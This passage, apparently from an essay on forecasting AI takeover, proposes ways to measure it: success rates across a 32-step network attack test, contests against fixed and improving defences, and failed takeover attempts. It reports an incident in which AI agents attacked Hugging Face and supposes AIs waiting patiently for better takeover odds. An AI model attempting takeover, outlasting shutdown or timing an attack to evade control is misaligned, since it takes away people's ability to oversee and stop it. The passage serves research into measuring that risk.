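Testers could learn a lot by measuring how one model's success rate falls as a single plan gets longer, which avoids mixing easy and hard tasks. The table shows three possible patterns that each give a 19% chance of finishing a 32-step plan.

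| Pattern of failure | First 8 steps | First 16 steps | All 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk at every step | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| Risk falls as the plan goes on | 49% | 34% | 19% |
| One hard step near the end | 100% | 100% | 19% |

If the risk of failure is the same at each step, that would support the view that the curve is steep but continuous. If the risk falls in later steps, that would suggest a flatter curve. If a single hard step is the obstacle, testers would need to track success on that step across several models. AISI could already calculate success rates for parts of its 32-step network attack test, since the share of runs that get past step 8 is the success rate for the first eight steps. Ten runs would probably reveal a single hard step, but distinguishing a 66% success rate from a 49% one would take closer to 100.

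Testers could also run each new model against defences that stay the same from year to year and against the best defences available at the time. If the models' success rate rose steeply against the fixed defences but barely changed against the improving ones, that would support Christiano's version of the gradual view. If it rose quickly against both, defences would be falling behind.

Testing the same AI against defences of different strengths would help measure the exponent m in the ratio formula, which describes how decisive a contest is. If an AI wins half its contests and its opponents then become twice as strong, its success rate should fall to 33% if m is 1 and 6% if m is 4. A contest on a simulated network is much smaller than a takeover, but even a rough value of m from one with live defenders would be better than a guess.

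Failed takeover attempts would be the most direct evidence. If AIs attempt takeovers at 20% odds, about four attempts should fail for every one that succeeds, so people could see many failures if the curve is gradual. On a steep or discontinuous curve, few models would have middling odds, and there might be no serious failures before a success. However, failures would also be absent on a gradual curve if AIs were patient enough to wait for better odds. The attempts people did see would come disproportionately from AIs that were impatient or overestimated their chances, so their failure rate would make AI in general look weaker than it was.

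How takeover attempts fail may be more informative than how many there are. The attack on Hugging Face, which Cotra felt was more than halfway to a full takeover, mostly ended when the agents lost their computers. If agents in a later incident kept going after a similar shutdown, that would suggest the odds of a successful takeover had risen, even if people eventually stopped them.
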